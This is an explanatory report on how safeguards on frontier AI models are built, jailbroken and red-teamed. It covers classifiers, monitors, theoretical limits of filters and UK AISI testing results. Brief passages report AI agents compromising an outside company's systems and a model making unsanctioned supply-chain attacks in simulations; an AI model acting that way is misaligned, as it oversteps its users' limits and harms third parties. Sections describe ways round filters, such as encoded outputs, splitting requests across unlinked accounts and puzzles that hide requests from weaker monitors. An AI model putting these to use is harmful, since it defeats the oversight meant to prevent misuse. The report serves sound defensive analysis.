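# How easily the safeguards on frontier AI models are broken, and what developers should have to explain

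## Safeguards, jailbreaks and residual risk

Large AI models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Some of these abilities would also help someone trying to break into a network or make a weapon. Developers therefore add safeguards to their most capable models, known as frontier models, to stop them from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

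Models learn dangerous things along with everything else in their training data, which includes encyclopaedia articles, news stories and computer programs. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, explains that a model in its raw form will describe how to make dangerous substances from household items if a user coaxes it. Developers can filter some of this material out before training, but *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, gives two reasons why filtering is not enough. First, much of the knowledge is dual use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful purposes. The biology that helps a model with vaccines, for example, also bears on making a pathogen worse. Second, a model can work out dangerous things by combining facts that are harmless individually.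 Developers can also try to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject, but a little extra training may bring the knowledge back.

The knowledge mostly stays in the model, so safeguards have to control when the model shares it, which is often hard to do from the text of a request alone. Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that the same words can be innocent or dangerous depending on who sends them and why, so a system that checks only the words will refuse some honest people and help some dishonest ones.

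### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a customer asks an AI model for a working program that breaks into a water utility's control system. The model is hosted, meaning that it runs on the developer's computers and customers can only send requests and get answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the obstacles this customer would face. (A system card is a report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model.) OpenAI had reason to build many obstacles, because Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model it placed at its "Critical" level of cyber capability.

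The model itself should refuse harmful requests. In refusal training, the developer shows a model thousands of requests that it should turn down, and the model learns to recognise others like them. OpenAI also trained Astra to resist jailbreak attempts, and gave it a second, stricter boundary that the company can switch on for accounts it considers risky. The Frontier Model Forum notes that refusal training changes a model's behaviour but leaves its knowledge in place. The model may still be able to write the program for attacking the water utility, and an unusually phrased request may get it to do so.

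For that reason developers also use classifiers, separate models that screen requests, reasoning or answers and can block them. On Astra these work in two tiers. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. If it does, the conversation goes to a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This model works out where the answer falls in a list of threats and blocks high-risk answers. Using two tiers makes sense because screening every message carefully takes computing power and slows the answers down. Anthropic's classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model likewise cover both what the user asks and what the model produces. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and a less capable model answers instead.

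Another kind of classifier works on the model's internal activity, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. If the classifier detects a pattern that suggests harmful content is coming, OpenAI's system stops sending words to the user while a separate check examines the content and either blocks the answer or lets it resume. OpenAI uses this only for higher-risk cases. Such classifiers need little computing power and can sometimes detect a problem when the request and the answer both look harmless, though developers generally have to retrain them for each new model.

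Recent models also write out a chain of thought, a long stretch of reasoning, before they answer, and a monitor can screen that too. Astra has such a monitor, which can pause or end a conversation, but its main purpose is to catch the model going beyond what its user asked for. That doesn't help when the user has bad intentions. The Frontier Model Forum lists screening reasoning for harmful intent among promising research directions, but cautions that models may learn to produce reasoning that looks benign.

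If the customer keeps trying, the company can use the account's activity as evidence. OpenAI escalates accounts that cross certain risk thresholds to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. It may then tighten blocking on the account, cut off its access to advanced cyber or biological help, or ban it. This safeguard depends on records, which is why Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, a change that it admits has hurt it somewhat with customers. The safeguard is also imprecise, since companies have to follow a huge volume of activity and are wary of shutting out legitimate users.

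The customer may well be legitimate, perhaps hired by the utility to test its defences. In that case every refusal so far has been a false positive, a harmless request that a safeguard blocked. Developers address this by restricting access to a more permissive version to people or organisations that prove who they are and what they do. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that called for a demonstration exploit (a program proving that a flaw is usable) under ordinary safeguards, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the company's access level for vetted defenders. Even at that level, it fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of cyber work without such limits. Anthropic releases one model under two names. Its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 generation describes Claude Fable as the version for general use, with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude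 Mythos as the same model with a different level of safeguards. Vetting makes access depend more on who is asking and less on what they ask, as Wybitul proposes. It also makes trusted users' accounts worth stealing, and OpenAI includes compromised accounts of this kind in its list of threats.

Developers call this arrangement defence in depth. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes the usual analogy of slices of Swiss cheese in a row, where one slice covers the holes in the next. The layers help less when they fail on the same requests. Suppose three layers each miss one harmful request in ten. If their failures are independent, one request in a thousand gets through all three. If the same odd phrasing gets past every layer, one in ten still gets through. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that they are less likely to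 fail together. But attackers search for phrasing that gets past every layer rather than sending requests at random, so the one-in-a-thousand figure is optimistic.

A developer can also set its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A larger margin blocks more honest users, but an attacker who gets slightly past the blocking boundary gets help only with requests that aren't very dangerous.

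### A lucky answer and a reusable method

When a chatbot says something it should not, it is hard to tell from a screenshot how much has gone wrong. In a hypothetical test, a tester has a list of 20 forbidden questions, each covering one step of a cyberattack. One user spends an evening rewording a single question until the model answers it, but the same wording fails on the other 19. A second user finds a method that works unchanged on 18 of the 20. The first user may have the more embarrassing screenshot, but only the second has a method that could get a person through most of an attack and could be shared with others.

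The second user has a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, compares it to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information over the many exchanges that a harmful project needs. On biological weapons, OpenAI is likewise less worried about one bad answer, because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. Anthropic distinguishes universal jailbreaks from minor ones, which reach only into the safety margin, and narrow harmful ones, which unlock some specific dangerous behaviour.

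Whoever runs the test decides how many questions a jailbreak must get answered to count as universal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on a newer generation of classifiers, counted an attack as universal only if it drew answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. Under a similar rule, a method that gets answers to 18 questions out of 20 would not be universal. A statement that testers found no universal jailbreak therefore means little unless the reader knows the threshold.

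The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which a jailbreak obtains usable harmful help. In the example it is 5% for the first user and 90% for the second. The rate depends on a judge, often another AI model, to decide which answers count. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns that this judge can be highly imperfect, and that a precise measure can still be invalid. For example, defining bad behaviour as any answer containing the word "hibiscus" would give an exact number that has nothing to do with safety. Rewording a request to get it past a filter may also make it harmless. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) therefore counts an attack as successful only when the monitor raises no flag and an automatic grader finds the answer harmful.

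The number of tries matters at least as much. If a method works 7% of the time and each try is independent, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. One of OpenAI's tests accounts for this by counting a success for the model only if it withstands every attempt within a given budget. Comparing rates from studies with different judges or budgets takes a good deal of care.

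### Two neighbouring problems

Jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, are easy to confuse with prompt injection, in which a third party hijacks someone else's AI. For example, a user might ask an AI agent to summarise some web pages, one of which contains hidden instructions that make the agent send off the user's files. The terms do overlap in practice, since OpenAI also speaks of "direct" prompt injection when users try to override a system's own instructions. Figures for one also get cited for the other. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports in a passage on prompt injection that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts.

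This section is about people who deliberately misuse a model, but a model can also do harm that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats this as a separate route to serious cyber damage, and refers to an incident in which AI agents working on a hacking test compromised an outside company's systems. Better monitoring may help with both problems, but evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

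### When anyone can download the model

Almost everything in the water utility example depended on the developer running the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the parameters, which are the numbers that training produced. A person who runs such a model at home has no account to lose, and no classifier checks the answers unless they install one. Honest businesses that build on open-weight models can and do add their own filters, but an attacker will not.

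The only remaining safeguards are those the developer built into the parameters, chiefly refusal training and any filtering of the training data. Further training on as few as several dozen harmful examples can undo refusal training, according to research cited by the Frontier Model Forum. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the New York Times in 2026 that the job was very complicated a year earlier but now takes only a phone.

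Safeguards on open-weight models are also harder to repair. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has a separate category for "maintenance safeguards", which keep the other safeguards working as new jailbreaks appear. The developer of a hosted model can update a classifier for every customer at once, but publishing a better version of an open-weight model doesn't replace the copies people have already downloaded.

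Open-weight models limit what safeguards on hosted models can achieve. The *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in November 2025. If that gap holds, a safeguard on a hosted model keeps a capability out of general circulation for some months. That delay may be valuable, particularly if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses the model can exploit.

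### Uplift and residual risk

The severity of a successful jailbreak depends on uplift, which is how much the model adds to what an attacker could do without it. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that date, when by assumption no other tool could, would rate as serious. The same jailbreak today would score zero for capability gain, since every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak's score can therefore fall because dangerous tools have become common, even though attackers are no worse off.

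Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. Some developers and outside researchers have begun to estimate it from two kinds of evidence: how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and expert judgement about how many people would try, with what skills and how much patience. A crude version of the sum, for each kind of attacker, is

expected harm = (number who try) × (chance of getting past the safeguards) × (uplift, as the added chance of causing the harm) × (size of the harm).

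Nobody knows these quantities well, but the form of the sum is useful. A jailbreak mainly affects the second term, so a success rate alone is not enough to judge the risk. If uplift is near zero, a model that anyone can jailbreak in minutes adds almost no risk of this kind. A model may be too dangerous to release even if an expert needs several weeks to break it, provided that uplift and harm are both very large.

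Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims that its safeguards are unbreakable. OpenAI thinks it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model built on deep learning, and aims to make finding them slow and laborious. Anthropic suspects, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance. Davies reported in December 2025 that his team had broken every model it had tried. How much time, money and skill does it take to break the safeguards, and how much of the dangerous material can be obtained that way? If a determined person can break them, what should developers have to explain about the risk they have decided to accept on everyone's behalf?

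## Theory: why a filter cannot stop every misuse

Davies's team broke every model it tried, possibly because developers were in a hurry. But there are general reasons to expect gaps even in a carefully built filter (a classifier or any similar check). Some need only arithmetic, and others are theorems whose assumptions matter as much as their conclusions.

### A small chance, many times over

Suppose an attacker has a 0.001 chance of getting a harmful request past a filter on each independent try. Over a thousand tries, the chance of at least one success is

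1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

About 3,000 tries bring the chance of at least one success to 95%. A filter ten times stronger cuts the chance over 1,000 tries to just under 10%, but an attacker who can make 10,000 tries still has a 63% chance.

The same arithmetic limits what a developer can learn from testing. If a thousand independent test attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), and the public may send many millions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to address this by extrapolating from test queries to the far larger number sent after release. The forecast depends on later queries resembling the test queries, which is a risky assumption when someone is looking for unusual ones.

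Independence is a strong assumption too. If a filter always gives the same verdict on the same request, sending that request a thousand times counts as only one try. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues more generally that repeated tries count separately only if they are genuinely different. The chance of success may also vary between requests. Suppose one request in ten has a 1% chance per try and the other nine have no chance at all. The average chance is still 0.001, but a thousand tries now succeed on about 10% of the requests rather than 63%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the slow rise in measured success rates to this kind of averaging, though *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the exact shape of the curve.

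### Ten attackers in a million requests

Suppose that 10 of every million requests are malicious, and that a filter blocks 95% of those and 0.5% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 9 or 10 malicious ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one block in 530 is correct.

This filter is fairly good. It falls short because attackers are rare. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) is about predicting violent crime, but its arithmetic holds for any yes-or-no classifier. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the classifier is to flag a true case than a false one. Here the ratio is 95 / 0.5 = 190. If 1% of cases are true, a ratio of 99 is enough for half the flags to be right, and this filter easily exceeds that. If only 10 cases in a million are true, getting half the flags right requires a ratio of about 100,000. To reach that ratio, a filter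 that catches 95% of attacks could block no more than 9 or 10 harmless requests per million.

The developer can also raise or lower the blocking threshold. The percentages used for this table are invented, but the pattern is typical. The last column assumes that the tries are independent.

| Setting | Malicious requests caught, of 10 | Harmless requests blocked, per million | Tries for an even chance of getting through |
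|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 7 | 500 | 2 |
| Middle | 9.5 | 5,000 | 14 |
| Strict | 9.9 | 50,000 | 69 |

Going from the middle setting to the strict one blocks 45,000 more harmless requests and catches, on average, less than half of one more malicious request. But it also means that an attacker who keeps trying needs 69 tries, instead of 14, for an even chance of success. Whether that justifies blocking so many more harmless requests depends on how much harm one success could do, so a developer might accept a wide safety margin for biological weapons and a narrow one for insults. To block fewer harmless requests and also miss fewer malicious ones, the developer would need a more accurate filter rather than a stricter one.

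Another option is to check fewer requests. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends concentrating checks on high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of the traffic. The two-tier classifiers on OpenAI's Astra have a similar effect. If the first tier sends the second tier all 10 malicious requests and 1% of the harmless ones, the second tier checks about 10,000 harmless requests and, at the same 0.5% rate, wrongly blocks only 50 of them. The real number is probably higher, because these harmless requests come largely from biologists and security workers and look the most like attacks.

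### Behaviour that training makes rare

Refusal training makes harmful answers unlikely. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether that is enough. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊, where the bad component has a small weight α:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

A model adapts to the text it receives, so a prompt can shift these weights. Their main theorem is that, for any α above zero, some prompt brings the model's average behaviour within a small distance ε of the bad component's, or below it. The length of prompt that guarantees this, in sentences, is

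(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4),

where β measures how sharply the two components differ per sentence.

Making bad behaviour rarer adds little protection, because the prompt length in the formula grows only with the logarithm of that rarity. From experiments on Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues suggest values of 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of 4.3 sentences when log 1/α is 18 and 6.7 when it is 30. Making the behaviour about 160,000 times rarer therefore lengthens the prompt by less than two and a half sentences. A developer who draws a thousand answers and returns only the best-behaved one adds another 1.4 sentences.

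The paper's abstract extends this to any behaviour with a finite probability, within the framework, but the theorem has further conditions. The bad component must stay bad whatever the prompt and remain distinguishable from the good one however long the text grows, and the model's parameters must stay fixed. The result does not cover training that removes a behaviour completely, or a filter outside the model. Nobody can extract a real "bad component", so Wolf and colleagues ran their experiments on models tuned to show traits such as disagreeableness. A model can have such traits without knowing anything useful about pathogens, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about weapons.

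More worryingly, the paper conjectures that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. On two traits, β was about five times larger in the model with safety training than in the one without.

### Judging what a text means

A filter outside the model might catch misuse that training fails to prevent. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that such a filter has trouble judging meaning. It can easily find a banned phrase, but working out what a computer program will do is much harder. Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour belongs to a permitted class, unless that class contains every behaviour or none. So no filter can correctly sort all possible programs into malware and harmless software.

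Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and produce answers of limited length. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show more exactly when an error-free filter is possible. If a model can produce every finite text, such a filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. If no such algorithm exists, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

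A filter that makes infinitely many mistakes may still make them very rarely, and Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem puts no lower limit on the average error. If answers have a maximum length, an error-free filter exists in principle, because a finite list of forbidden texts would be enough, but no general method can produce the right filter for every length. A low average error still offers little protection against an attacker, who looks for the exceptions. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that rules set a tolerated error rate for a specified use and adversary, instead of requiring that a model never produce anything harmful.

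*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) derives related limits from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes such theorems as general worst-case results that do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

A second theorem by Glukhov and colleagues does cover answers of limited length. A harmful text is still harmful when it is written in a code the user can read. If the model can apply any reversible code, and the censor does not know which codes the user can undo, any innocent-looking answer might be an encoded harmful one. A censor that must treat a text and its encoded version alike can then only permit everything or forbid everything. The theorem relies on strong assumptions, namely that the model follows arbitrarily complicated instructions without error and that the censor sees only the answer. The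 strict result no longer holds if the censor also reads the request, as many deployed systems do.

### Harmless pieces, harmful whole

Even a filter that classifies every single answer correctly can miss harm that is spread over several. Glukhov and colleagues point out that someone can ask for the parts of a dangerous project in separate conversations, each part harmless on its own, and assemble them elsewhere. But this attacker has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. In the extreme case, a model will supply every letter of the alphabet, but the letters only help someone who already knows what to spell.

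Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, quantify what users would lose if a provider closed this gap. They measure how much a set of answers raises an attacker's confidence in a forbidden conclusion, and examine what happens if the provider caps that amount. In their simplest scheme, the provider randomly returns either the real answer or a blank. Suppose the most revealing answer leaks one unit of forbidden information, leaks add up, and the provider wants to allow no more than one unit over 100 questions. Each question then has a 1% chance of getting a real answer, whether or not the user is honest.

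Their more general theorem is less bleak. A cap on leakage also limits what an honest user can learn, but the limit is strict only when that user wants much the same knowledge as the attacker. For example, a vaccine researcher would lose a great deal, while a novelist would lose hardly anything.

### A filter weaker than its model

Filters have to run quickly and use little computation, so they are usually much smaller than the models they guard. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that a filter can fail because of this difference. Their proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to make but take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve. A harmful request can be locked inside a puzzle that a strong model has time to solve but a quick filter doesn't, so the filter cannot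 detect the request.

Ball and colleagues prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, *there exists* a model, and a source of harmful prompts for it, that no filter running significantly faster than the model can distinguish from the harmless source. They build this model for the proof, and admit that its behaviour may be contrived. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), is therefore stronger than the theorem, which does not prove that any particular commercial model has such a hole.

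Ball and colleagues reply that a regulator or other outsider who cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works whatever the model contains, and that one counterexample rules out such a filter. This seems right for outsiders, but a developer is better placed to guard its own model because it can use classifiers that read the model's internal activity, which the theorem does not cover.

Their second theorem concerns filters on a model's answers, and holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. For this theorem, though, they construct the measure of harm as well as the model, and the filter cannot consult that measure. They note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a hard case is a complex business plan that quietly excludes certain clients. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), the later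 version of the paper, concludes that resources for safety must match or exceed those for capability. That requirement is reasonable for a guarantee against every possible model, but the theorems do not show that it applies to a developer willing to tolerate some failures.

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) looked for such a limit in practice. As they gave filters more computation, the rate of harmful answers fell and then levelled off above zero. However, they used keywords to identify harmful answers and tested fairly simple filters, so this is weak evidence about better filters.

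### When tries are not free

These theorems are of little use for estimating how difficult or expensive an attack is, and the 63% figure applies only if failed tries carry no penalty. Suppose the developer detects every failed try and bans an account after the third. The chance of success per account falls from 63% to 0.3%, and the attacker needs more than 300 accounts to make a thousand tries. But honest people also trigger the filter. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a customer who sends a thousand harmless requests gets blocked five times on average, so a simple three-strikes rule would ban the most active users. The developer has to look at patterns of use instead, or pay people to review accounts.

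Looking at a user's whole history also helps against misuse that is split into harmless requests. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found this approach promising where many existing defences struggled. However, the approach works only if the developer can tell which requests belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) tested ten monitoring policies against tasks split over accounts that the provider could not link. The acceptable limits were refusing 1% of similar harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded those limits. The paper concludes that effective defences need additional measures, such as reliable identity checks or a cost for opening new accounts.

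Fixing jailbreaks quickly matters because a serious misuse project takes time. If an attacker needs 30 days of help and the developer fixes each jailbreak within three days, the attacker has to find at least ten in a row. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates risk over time, with inputs for the number of attempts, the effort each one takes and the day a universal jailbreak appears. In the simulation, the safeguards slow attackers until that day and have no effect afterwards.

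The inputs to such a simulation have to be measured. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), for example, estimates an attacker's costs from the price of each query and from how common and varied the working jailbreaks are.

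## Tests by government red teams

One input to such a simulation is the effort it takes to find a jailbreak, which the UK government employs people to measure. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, released its first technical results in May 2024. AISI had tested leading models for dangerous abilities and for the strength of their safeguards, and found all of them highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. People with no special skill could probably have broken these models, so there was little reason to measure how long an expert took.

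AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. Its chapter on safeguards reports how long experts took to get past them, which had by then become worth measuring.

### How AISI attacks a model

This work is a form of red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it with permission. Expert testers pose as malicious users and try to get answers that the company's policy forbids. The company gives AISI access to the model through a programming interface, sometimes before release and sometimes with safeguards that differ from those in the public version.

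AISI looks for strong universal jailbreaks. It counts a jailbreak only if the model's answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, because some attacks leave a model willing to answer anything but no longer able to answer well. AISI measures how robust the safeguards are by how much expert time was spent finding the attack. It keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

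The testers often see more than a customer would. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI had "grey box" access to that model, meaning more than an ordinary user has but less than the developer has. Its testers could see the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and, immediately, how the classifiers had labelled each message. A real attacker whose request fails has to guess which layer stopped it and why.

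### Ten minutes and seven hours

By December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, but the effort required had changed considerably. AISI gives the example of two tests on biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. On the first system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a vulnerability that was already public. Breaking the second system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak. Both attacks worked about equally well once found, so the roughly fortyfold difference is in the time needed to find them.

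AISI attributes the improvement to extra layers of safeguards, including Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's training of models to reason about safety rules, and to companies working harder to find and fix universal jailbreaks. The result is consistent with the chance of at least one successful attack rising with the number of attempts.

The factor of 40 is rough, because each time comes from a single search and depends partly on luck. If the two systems were equally strong, and an expert had the same chance of success in every minute of searching, the second search would still take at least 40 times as long as the first in about one pair of tests out of 41. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, particularly as a public trick was enough for the first system. But the true ratio of average effort could be much higher or lower than 40, and AISI chose which pair of tests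 to show.

It is also unclear how much of the difference reflects six months of progress and how much reflects a more careful developer. AISI does not name the two systems, so they may come from different companies. AISI also found that experts needed very different amounts of time to break the safeguards of two recent models from different providers on the same kind of request.

### Which models and which requests

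The seven-hour result comes from testing a well-defended system on a subject its safeguards cover strongly. In the same round of testing, AISI found that some recent systems could be broken with basic, publicly available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. It attributes the difference mostly to how much a company invests in building and testing its defences, and to which of its models it chooses to protect with the best ones.

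The safeguards on a single model can be uneven too. AISI often found jailbreaks much more easily for requests outside biology, partly because a company may build a classifier for one subject and rely on refusal training for the others. Biology may also be easier to defend where the dangerous requests have few innocent uses, because a developer can block those without annoying many customers. A request to find flaws in software, by contrast, may well come from the person who has to fix them. Even within one subject, models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

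AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The correlation was very weak (R² = 0.097), with differences in capability accounting for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The competition tested AI agents, so the result is only a loose guide to how models handle questions about pathogens, but it doesn't support the hope that safeguards will improve by themselves as models do. AISI adds that, in practice, a more capable model may even be easier to attack if it understands messages that a weaker monitor doesn't. Ball and colleagues' proof relies on the same gap between model and filter.

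Safeguards fared worst on open-weight models. AISI broke them much faster than those on well-defended closed models, and in about the same time as those on closed models from less careful companies. Training-data filtering is one of the few remedies, and in October 2026 AISI reported on a test of it in open-weight protein models. The filtering was effective and selective in what it removed, but its effects did not necessarily survive further training.

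Strong safeguards on the best models can still provide a delay, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". This buffer is fairly short. In 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

### Named models in 2026

AISI said it would publish regular editions of its trends report, but its blog listed no second edition by late October 2026. The newer evidence comes from tests of single models, which have the advantage that readers know which model was tested.

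AISI published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 around the end of April 2026. Six hours of expert work produced a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including when the model acted as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem in the version it sent back kept AISI from verifying whether the changes worked.

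Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is the model that the US government ordered offline in June 2026. AISI needed a few hours to get single harmful answers from it and two more days to get it to complete some multi-step tasks.

The two days are probably the more important number, since OpenAI estimates that serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of turns. If a jailbreak gets each step past the safeguards 95% of the time, a 100-step task has only a 0.6% chance of finishing without a block. At 99.5% per step, the chance is about 61%. These figures exaggerate the difference because an attacker can resume after a block, but a jailbreak that is good enough for questions may still be nearly useless for long tasks.

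OpenAI published GPT-5.6's system card on 9 July 2026, after several rounds in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI tried to fix the safeguards. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, and often developed them within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks that involved finding software vulnerabilities and writing programs to exploit them. The jailbreaks appeared not to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks.

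OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak that AISI reported before launch, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones, even though OpenAI had also run its own large automated search for universal jailbreaks in the same model. The repairs would still have been very useful if, for instance, the first round took AISI two hours and the last took two days. OpenAI does not say how long each round took, so a reader cannot tell whether the safeguards were getting harder to break or AISI was finding each new weakness at the same speed.

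The safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the GPT-5.6 family, held in other tests that used the same attacks on several models. Those results are compatible with AISI's because a fixed set of attacks tests whether known methods still work, while AISI's testers can study one system and change their approach after each failure.

### Tests with the safeguards off

OpenAI says that its own teams, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and four private red-teaming companies tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, for jailbreaks. It does not mention jailbreak testing by a government institute. AISI did examine Astra before release, but its paper *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) is about attacks the model made without being asked. The testers had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers to see what it would attempt.

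AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also used models without cyber safeguards. The target was Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had not planted a way in. Both Astra models solved the exercise, AISI's hardest of its kind to date. Because Astra's safeguards were not running, the result is not evidence that they are weak. A successful jailbreak could do more harm, however, since a person who got past the safeguards completely would have a model much more capable of cyberattacks than GPT-5.5.

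A new model's safeguards may need to be tested from the beginning, even if its predecessor did well. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had become less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects, and adjusted what the models refuse.

### The US institute

The United States has a similar body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with both AISI and CAISI, and says the work has improved security. It cites joint red teaming of safeguards against biological misuse and end-to-end security testing of its products. AISI's testing included the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and of ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer.

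The two governments also test models together. AISI worked with CAISI's predecessor to evaluate an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. Its main finding was that the model trailed the leading closed US models in cyber capability. Like the Zero Energy results, this finding concerns what a model can do and doesn't measure how well its safeguards hold.

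### What an expert hour measures

Expert time has a clear advantage over attack success rate as a measure because it shows how much work the attack took. An attacker also has to find or pay for skilled labour, so a developer can ask whether the people it worries about could get seven hours of an expert's time, as criminal groups and governments plainly could.

Expert test times are a much less clear guide to how long a lone amateur would need, because they don't include the years the tester spent learning the trade. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the one on its second system. Someone without the right skills might never manage it, so a novice's time can't be estimated by multiplying the expert's time by some factor.

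Privileged access further reduces the time testers need to break a safeguard. An expert who can read the monitor's reasoning may learn in a minute what would take an outsider a day of failed requests. Testers also have permission to attack, so their times don't include delays from account bans. If AISI needs six hours under these conditions, an equally skilled outsider would probably need more. AISI could measure the difference by also timing a second team of similar skill that has only an ordinary customer account.

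Other features of the tests make the safeguards look stronger than they are. A government team has a limited budget and many models to test, while a determined attacker can keep trying for months. There may be many attackers, and only one has to succeed. Finding a jailbreak is also much harder than using one. If an expert spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak and shares it with a thousand people, that is about 25 seconds of work per person. A jailbreak that few people could find may therefore be usable by many until the developer notices and fixes it.

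How quickly a developer fixes jailbreaks therefore matters as much as how many hours each one takes to find. In the earlier example of a 30-day project and three-day fixes, the attacker had to find at least ten jailbreaks in a row. At seven expert hours each, that is 70 hours of work, or less than two ordinary working weeks. The work would take longer if later jailbreaks were harder to find or the attacker lost access, and less time if the developer failed to detect every jailbreak promptly. If each fix took 30 days, the attacker would need only one jailbreak, which would take seven hours to find.

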